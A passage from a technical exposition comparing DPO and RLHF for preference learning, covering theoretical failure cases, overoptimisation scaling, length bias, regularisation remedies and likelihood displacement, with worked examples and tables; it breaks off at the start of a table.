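$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,P_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $P_r$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times labellers compared $y$ with $y'$. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward $r^*$ onto the surface. If $r^*$ is on the surface, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't affect the result. Otherwise DPO can't fit every pair exactly, and the pairs that labellers compared most often have the most influence on the result.

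Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can fail, using an example with one prompt and three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability 1/3.

In this policy, the implicit reward of $y_1$ is $\beta\theta$ above that of $y_3$, and the implicit reward of $y_2$ is $\beta\theta$ below it. The true reward of $y_1$ is 1 point above that of $y_3$, and the true reward of $y_2$ is 2 points above it. No value of $\theta$ can put both implicit rewards above that of $y_3$, because $\theta$ would have to be positive for $y_1$ and negative for $y_2$.

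Now suppose nearly all the comparisons are between $y_1$ and $y_3$. Labellers prefer $y_1$ in 73% of them, and DPO matches that figure by setting $\beta\theta = 1$. This makes $y_2$, the best response, less likely than before. The table applies the formulas with $\beta = 1$.

| Training | $\theta$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
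| DPO, only $y_1$ and $y_3$ compared | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, only $y_1$ and $y_2$ compared | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | −1.0 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

In the second row, the policy ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$, the reverse of the true order, and its average reward is below that of the untrained model. More data would not help, since the calculation assumes unlimited comparisons with no labelling errors. The failure does not require an extreme imbalance, since DPO moves in the wrong direction once labellers compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs.

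If its reward model is accurate, RLHF can't produce a policy with lower average reward than the starting policy. The starting policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as well on the RLHF objective must have at least as much average reward. This argument holds for any policy class, but it fails when the reward model is wrong.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which exploits the fact that some differences in reward have no effect on the policy that RLHF produces. Subtract 2 from each reward in the example, which changes nothing, and split the result into two parts:

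$$(0,\,1,\,-1) = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\right) + \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,-1\right)$$

The policy can express the part $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ by setting $\beta\theta = -\tfrac12$. The remainder favours $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally, so near the starting point it gives no reason to move $\theta$ either way. AuxDPO adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward to absorb this remainder:

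$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

A penalty keeps the average of $\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ close to zero, which restricts $\delta$ to differences that would not affect the RLHF result. The method relies on an approximation that holds for large $\beta$. In the example, it gives $\theta = -0.050$ with $\beta = 10$, compared with $-0.053$ for exact RLHF. With $\beta = 1$, it moves $\theta$ only half the distance to the exact RLHF value.

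The theory applies less neatly to large models, which usually have far more parameters than the dataset has responses. In that case, $\delta = 0$ is probably the only exact solution, and AuxDPO would reduce to DPO. The implementation for large models therefore forces $\delta$ away from zero and enforces the restriction only approximately, one batch at a time.

AuxDPO still did well in tests on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. It answered 25.4% of them correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on MMLU-Pro questions instead, it scored 46.6% on held-out questions after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO in all twelve tests of how well the models ranked pairs of responses,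 although IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. Gopalan and colleagues didn't train a model with RLHF, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO gets close to the RLHF policy.

### When the reward model is limited too

Besides the policy, RLHF trains a reward model, which may be unable to represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the best policies that DPO and RLHF could reach with unlimited data, scoring each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

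| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy available. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the comparisons exactly. When both are limited, the outcome depends on which learned reward is better. If the reward model and the implicit reward can express exactly the same functions, the two methods perform equally well. Online DPO can then outperform both, because it collects comparisons on the current policy's responses. But it can't always make up for a limited policy. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme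 designed for online DPO.

They also argue that a policy is a harder function to learn than a reward model. A reward model only scores finished responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. This may explain why developers can use a small reward model with a large policy, as OpenAI did when it trained InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

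### Preferences that no score can represent

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they have a clear order. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. Under the model, the first two rates mean that A scores one point above B and B one point above C. A is then two points above C, so labellers should prefer it to C 88% of the time. No set of scores gives 73% for all three pairs. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C.

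Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of mismatch. Let $f(y,y')$ be the log-odds that labellers prefer $y$ to $y'$. If the log-odds are differences between scores, they cancel around any triangle of responses:

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

In the example, the sum is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. The triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$, is the average of the squared sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues prove that the best achievable DPO loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most $\mathcal{I}/24$ plus a term for the network's limited capacity. A larger network reduces the capacity term but not $\mathcal{I}$.

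Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error, so some of it is unavoidable, but the upper and lower bounds are far apart. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the lower bound is $\mathcal{I}/600$. The theory excludes unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating $\mathcal{I}$ from real data to future work, so the practical size of the problem remains unknown.

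With a finite number of comparisons, the bound also includes a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows and a term that can increase with network size. So a larger network can generalise worse from the same data, even though it can in principle fit preferences better.

Wills and colleagues connect the loss to what they call contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. This accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best. High accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers, because the policy may still favour the rejected response, or training may have made both responses less likely.

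If the labellers' preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, that alone doesn't make DPO and RLHF produce different policies. Both fit scores with the same loss, so if the reward model and the policy are equally flexible, both methods learn the same wrong scores and arrive at the same policy. That policy is no longer the best one for the labellers' preferences.

### Too few comparisons

If the comparisons leave out some responses, the DPO loss places no direct limit on them. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three responses and a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives $y_3$. The DPO loss is

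$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

which is at its minimum whenever $\pi(y_2) = 0$. A policy that gives $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ the other 10% is therefore as good, by this loss, as one that always gives $y_1$. RLHF rules this policy out because the KL penalty on $y_3$ is infinite.

The example breaks DPO's requirement that the reference model give every response a nonzero probability. But a milder version of the problem remains if the reference model produces $y_3$ 1% of the time. The DPO loss still has no term for $y_3$, while the KL penalty in RLHF applies to every response that the policy produces.

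RLHF can have the same problem, since the reward model has no data on $y_3$ either and may overrate it. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model did overrate some responses missing from the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while the KL penalty kept PPO from doing the same.

Even when the comparisons cover every response, there may be too few of them. Shi and colleagues study a case in which the reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that describe a response. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a DPO policy can't easily do so, because its token-by-token target mixes the reward with the reference model and may depend on all $d$ features. In a task with two-token responses and $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward is of order

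$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller.

This advantage requires a reward model limited to $k$ features, and finding the right ones generally takes too much computation at scale. A method that needs less computation has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and at that size this method's guarantee is worse than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a separate reward model can use data more efficiently than DPO, but not that an ordinary one will.

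### A reference model that favours the wrong response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF agree only if the reference model is good enough. Let $g_\pi = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy favours the preferred response. For the optimal RLHF policy,

$$g_{\pi^*} = g_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

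If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $g_{\pi^*}$ is negative, so the optimal policy also favours the rejected response. In that case, according to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives.

In the following example, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal optimum. Let $g$ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true reward difference of 1, RLHF's optimum raises $g$ by 10 nats from its value under the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 12 nats, the RLHF optimum still favours it by 2, so $g_\theta = -2$. With enough labels, 73% of them favour the preferred response, and the DPO loss is lowest when $\beta(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{ref}}) = 1$, which also gives $g_\theta = -2$.

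Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum favours the rejected response in this situation, and that DPO's substitution is valid whatever the sign of $g_{\pi^*}$. Their proof that the methods diverge treats each pair as having a fixed winner, so a wider gap always lowers the loss and DPO has no finite optimum. But this argument applies equally to a good reference model. It describes the problem with unanimous labels that IPO was designed to address.

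The training path is a more plausible reason for DPO and RLHF to give different models. In DPO, every pair's gradient starts with a weight of one half, whatever the reference model, and the weight shrinks only later, although Yang and colleagues say that the gradient is small when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. By the time the policy gives both responses equal probability, the weight is $\sigma(\beta g_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is then 0.23 if the reference model favoured the rejected response by 12 nats, and under 0.01 if it did so by 47. Training may therefore stall before the policy favours the preferred response, even when every label for the pair agrees.

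Yang and colleagues also apply a different standard of success, that the preferred response should be more likely than the rejected one. RLHF never guaranteed this, and it is a questionable requirement for whole responses, since longer ones tend to be less probable regardless of quality.

They report that 45.5% of pairs fail their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta = 0.1$. The reward term shifts $g$ by only 0.2 nats on average, while $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a standard deviation of 47. A shift of 0.2 nats implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which labellers would prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time, so either these labels are nearly random or the rewards are not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

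Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g_\pi]$ to the RLHF objective to favour the preferred response directly. The resulting loss makes DPO clear an extra margin:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, the value used in the experiments, the margin as written would exceed $10^{29}$ for two 100-token responses in which each token has a probability of one half, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version.

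On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a baseline's, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, CPO won 32.6% of the time, against 28.9% for DPO. The gap was wider when Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses to make it worse. CPO then scored 24% to 28% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO scored 15% to 17%.

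These results suggest that CPO works better when the starting model is bad, but they are not evidence that DPO differs from RLHF, because the main comparison includes no RLHF run and the KL penalty would keep RLHF close to the same damaged model. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, replacing negative values of $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with zero before applying the DPO loss. This scored 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO in the same test, so avoiding negative targets can't fully explain CPO's advantage.

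### Measured comparisons

In 2024, many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO and similar methods, while products such as ChatGPT used PPO. Xu and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to researchers using PPO badly. PPO improved considerably with large batches, normalised advantages (the estimates of how much better a response is than expected) and a reference model updated slowly towards the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

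This was strong evidence that DPO had not made PPO obsolete, but it was not a clean test of the theory, because a moving reference model loosens the KL penalty and so the improved PPO was solving a slightly different problem from DPO. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO improved when the labelled responses were closer to what the model itself produced, which is what we would expect if poor coverage was one of its problems.

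Shi and colleagues ran more controlled tests on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak and when both were, and Shi and colleagues attribute the latter result to the reward model being the weaker of the two. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This experiment is better evidence that ordinary reward models need less data than the theorem on sparse rewards, which doesn't cover them.

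The larger studies that Shi and colleagues cite had mostly similar results. Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF with a good reward model could beat DPO on the Tülu 2 models. Razin and colleagues (2026) found that DPO learned rewards less well than RLHF on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Swamy and colleagues (2026) found that online training gave DPO little benefit on a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

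In the original sentiment experiment, DPO beat PPO even when PPO used the true reward. Poor tuning of PPO, the problem Xu and colleagues identified, therefore explains the win better than a weak reward model, the explanation Shi and colleagues give.

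## Overoptimisation measured in DPO

Gao and colleagues showed that training against a reward model first raises a policy's true quality and then lowers it. DPO has no separate reward model, but the quality of a policy trained with it can rise and fall in much the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this systematically, for DPO, IPO and SLiC.

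### The same curve without a reward model

They used three open models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained each model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on about 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, using each of the three losses with seven values of $\beta$. To measure quality, they had each trained model summarise 256 new posts and asked GPT-4 whether each summary was better than the human-written one in the dataset.

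With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Most runs with a small $\beta$, which lets the policy move furthest, produced their best summaries after only 25% of the epoch. That is about 23,000 comparisons, or 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. After that, the KL divergence kept growing while the win rate declined. A win rate from 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the evidence is that the pattern recurs across runs, not that any two checkpoints differ. DPO and SLiC also showed this pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and a different dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue.

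At the same $\beta$, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference model than the others did, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The largest model's quality fell less, and under IPO it hardly fell at all. IPO also kept the policy closer to the reference model at a given $\beta$, as intended. This may explain part of its advantage, since a policy that stays close doesn't drift far enough for its quality to fall.

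Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they don't show which of Gao and colleagues' two formulas describes DPO.

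### What GPT-4's verdicts establish

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model both labelled the training data and measured quality. Here people labelled the data and GPT-4 measured quality, so some of the decline could come from differences between GPT-4's preferences and the labellers'.

GPT-4 is also biased towards long answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. DPO makes answers longer, so this bias probably did not cause the decline, though it may have shifted the peak. One advantage of GPT-4 as a judge is that it was not used in the training, so the policies had no opportunity to learn its weaknesses.

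Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, using the same reward model to label the comparisons and judge the results. With a small $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO's win rate still peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then fell, so the decline can happen even when the judge and the labels agree perfectly.

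### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO exaggerates. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the averages are 79.6 and 75.7. After DPO training on either dataset, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

Park and colleagues regressed the implicit reward on answer length to look for the cause. Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward among answers from the dataset, but 30% to 46% among the policy's own answers. A developer who checked only the dataset would have missed the bias.

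Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ points of reward for every token. Repeating the DPO derivation with the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ gives the loss

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1 in its favour. The pair's initial weight in training drops from 0.5 to 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

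The penalty kept answers close to their original length. At the same $\beta$ it made no statistically significant difference to win rates, but it allowed Park and colleagues to use a smaller $\beta$ without getting longer answers. At equal length, this improved win rates by almost 20% on dialogue and almost 15% on summaries. On dialogue, plain DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice their original length. With the penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs, and the final model had drifted less than 40% as far in KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO peaked early because it quickly exploited GPT-4's bias towards longer answers and then learned little else.

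Length does not explain every case. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalty changed the trade-off between drift and quality, and may have made the decline worse. It corrects only for length, and the policy can drift in many other ways. Length also explained more of the implicit reward in runs that stayed close to the reference model, whereas quality fell in runs that moved far from it, so length is unlikely to be the main cause of the late decline. Length explained the largest share of the implicit reward in the smallest model, perhaps because a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

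Other length corrections have appeared since. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adjusts how the loss counts the tokens of a long answer, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### Fitting the comparisons without writing better answers

Developers often judge a reward model by how often it ranks a pair of responses correctly. They can apply the same test to DPO's implicit reward, but Rafailov and colleagues found that it barely predicts the quality of the policy's answers. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak correlation, but it disappeared among models of the same size, because it came entirely from larger models being better on both measures.

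The training loss was no better than the accuracy as a guide to the win rate. In pretraining, by contrast, a lower loss usually means a better model. A likely reason is that the loss and the accuracy are both computed on responses already in the dataset, while the win rate is computed on responses the current policy generates.

### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. A matrix can represent the comparisons, with one row for each comparison and one column for every possible response to every prompt. Each row contains $+1$ for the preferred response, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the list of log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ gives the margin for that comparison, and the loss depends only on these margins.

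The Reddit data give the matrix 92,000 rows, far fewer than the number of possible responses to even one prompt. Many changes to the log-ratios therefore leave every margin the same. These changes form the matrix's null space.

Their example has one prompt and three responses. One comparison favours $y_1$ over $y_2$, another favours $y_2$ over $y_1$, and nobody has rated $y_3$. If $\rho$ is the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, the average loss is

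$$-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\beta\rho) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\beta\rho)$$

The loss is lowest at $\rho = 0$, where it equals $\log 2$ (about 0.69). Suppose the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Then every policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same probability reaches the minimum, however small that probability is. The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) |
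|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The last policy has moved only slightly from the reference model and has the highest loss. The one above it almost always gives the unrated response, without increasing its loss. (Rafailov and colleagues also include the policy that always gives $y_3$. The loss is undefined for that policy, but other policies can come arbitrarily close to it.) The KL penalty in RLHF would distinguish between all these policies except the second and third.

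The general result has two conditions. Every prompt must have some response that is missing from the data, and it must be possible to change the probabilities of the labelled responses alone while leaving every margin the same. Any dataset satisfies the second condition, because lowering the log-probabilities of all the labelled responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves their differences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition harder to satisfy than the first and offer contradictory labels as one way to do it. Contradictory labels matter instead because DPO's loss has no minimum when labels are unanimous.

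So far, this shows only what the loss permits. To test where training ends up, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network to make three choices in a row, with three options each time. They fine-tuned it on three example sequences, then trained it on a single comparison using DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data, and the preferred sequence often became less likely. One comparison is an extreme case, and the DPO results varied a lot between repeated runs, but the experiment confirms that training can move probability in this way.

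### How the cause differs from RLHF's

In RLHF, overoptimisation lowers quality largely because the reward model overrates unfamiliar responses. DPO never scores new responses during training, but an update can happen to raise the probability of an unlabelled response. The implicit reward of that response then rises too, and there is no label to correct it.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, describes DPO's problem as overfitting to the training data. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because many of the Pythia runs peaked before any comparison was repeated. The length bias also looks more like a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text than like memorisation, because it appears mainly in the policy's own answers.

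Nguyen and colleagues explain why DPO's built-in restraint weakens as the policy drifts. Near the start of training, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

where $\rho$ is now the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The middle term widens the margin and the squared term holds it back. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would push in the same direction as a KL penalty. DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this holds only while the policy is close to the model that wrote them. In an example with four responses, the squared term agreed well with a KL penalty at large $\beta$, but at small $\beta$ it could push the other way.

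An appendix by Rafailov and colleagues offers a further reason why a small $\beta$ is risky. They treat the policy as if it estimated, at each token, how good the possible continuations are. Their formula for the value of a position can be rearranged as

$$V = \beta \log \sum_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\, e^{A(t)/\beta}$$

where $A(t)$ is the estimated worth of continuing with token $t$. At large $\beta$, $V$ is close to the average worth of a token under the reference model. At small $\beta$, it approaches the worth of the best token. Suppose that a token with a reference probability of 1% never appears in the comparisons, and that the policy wrongly values it at 1 and every other token at 0. Then $V$ is 0.02 at $\beta = 1$, 0.54 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$. With a small $\beta$, one mistaken estimate is enough to make the tokens leading up to it look good as well.

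### Larger models

Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to go beyond 6.9 billion parameters, but other groups have since found that quality declines in larger models too. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and judged them with a separate reward model. The smaller model's quality could fall under both DPO and IPO after about 1,000 steps, roughly half an epoch, as the gap between preferred and rejected responses became very large. They report similar results for the 35-billion-parameter model on another dataset. The resistance IPO showed in the Pythia experiments therefore does not hold in general.

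Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for several epochs on UltraFeedback. Each model's win rate against its starting version rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The peak came much later than in the Pythia runs, so DPO does not always peak at 25% of an epoch. The timing presumably depends on the data, the learning rate and $\beta$.

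*RePO* (2025) tested a variant of DPO that filters out pairs whose margin is already large. Its GPT-4 win rates also followed the formula used for the Pythia models, even with the average implicit reward margin in place of the KL divergence.

### Stopping early and staying closer

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, but a developer needs to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the obvious signal, the loss on held-out comparisons, selects a suboptimal checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that early stopping was important for its open models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The developers instead tuned the size of the preference dataset, training for one epoch on varying amounts of data and comparing the resulting models on a suite of benchmarks.

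Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that are easier to measure, both based on the policy's ten most probable tokens at each position. The signs are a fall in the total probability of those tokens and a fall in their entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability among them. In their tests, both signs reliably indicated declining quality.

Raising $\beta$ is the standard way to regularise more strongly, but its effect on a real training run is irregular. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) models training as stopping once the gradient on a pair falls below a threshold $\tau$, which gives a final margin of

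$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

in nats. With $\tau = 0.01$, the margin is 8 nats at $\beta = 0.5$, 22 at 0.1 and 28 at 0.05. It then shrinks to 23 at 0.03 and to zero at 0.02, where the gradient is too small for training to begin. Past a certain point, then, lowering $\beta$ makes the policy move less. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts the strength of the penalty during training instead, and reports a higher peak than DPO's on Anthropic's dialogue data.

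Other methods change the loss. RPO adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. χPO adds a second divergence, which grows much faster than KL when the policy makes a response far more likely than the reference model did. IS-DPO, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, gives each pair less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce the pair's two responses, so training slows down by itself. In the summarisation test with $\beta = 0.01$, χPO and IS-DPO avoided the decline, while RPO and the length penalty did not. IS-DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30 nats.

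The same group compared the methods after one epoch at a more usual $\beta$ of 0.05. The dialogue columns give win rates against the preferred responses in Anthropic's data, and the last column gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Dialogue, judged by a reward model | Dialogue, judged by GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.81% |
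| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.71% |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.77% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.85% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.33% |

GPT-4 rated RPO and χPO below plain DPO on dialogue, so stronger regularisation can reduce quality when the drift is moderate. The two judges' scores differ most for the length penalty, which scored 2 points above DPO with the reward model and 13 points below it with GPT-4. GPT-4's bias towards long answers may explain some of that gap.

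Barla and colleagues instead use an ensemble method, PEPO, which splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. To generate text, it takes the lowest probability any of the policies gives, then rescales the results. A response that nobody rated may gain probability in one policy by accident, but it is less likely to do so in all of them. With two or three policies, the win rate rose and then levelled off. With more, it fell on two of the three models, because each policy had less data.

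At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting Llama model, compared with 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with supervised fine-tuning. On Mistral the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. PEPO takes longer than DPO to generate text because it has to run several policies at once. Barla and colleagues also prove that PEPO needs data covering only the responses that a good policy would give, whereas DPO needs data covering those of every possible policy. The proof applies to a finite list of prompts and responses with a separate probability for each, not to a neural network.

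## Why DPO can make preferred answers less likely

DPO trains a policy to widen the gap between a preferred response and a rejected one, but the gap can widen while both responses become less likely. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.626 |
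| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.626 |

Policy A doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. Policy B halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. Both changes widen the gap between the log-ratios by $\log 4$, so the loss is the same. But policy B gives a response other than these two 85% of the time, and the comparison contains no information about how good those other responses are.

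In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on the same 100 dialogue comparisons for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred responses and from −259 to −437 for rejected ones, so the gap between them grew from 12 nats to 129.

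The null-space argument shows that the DPO loss permits displacement, but not why training so often causes it or which responses become more likely instead.

### Training on a single word

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many examples or tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen without any of these. They trained on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

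| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred word | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
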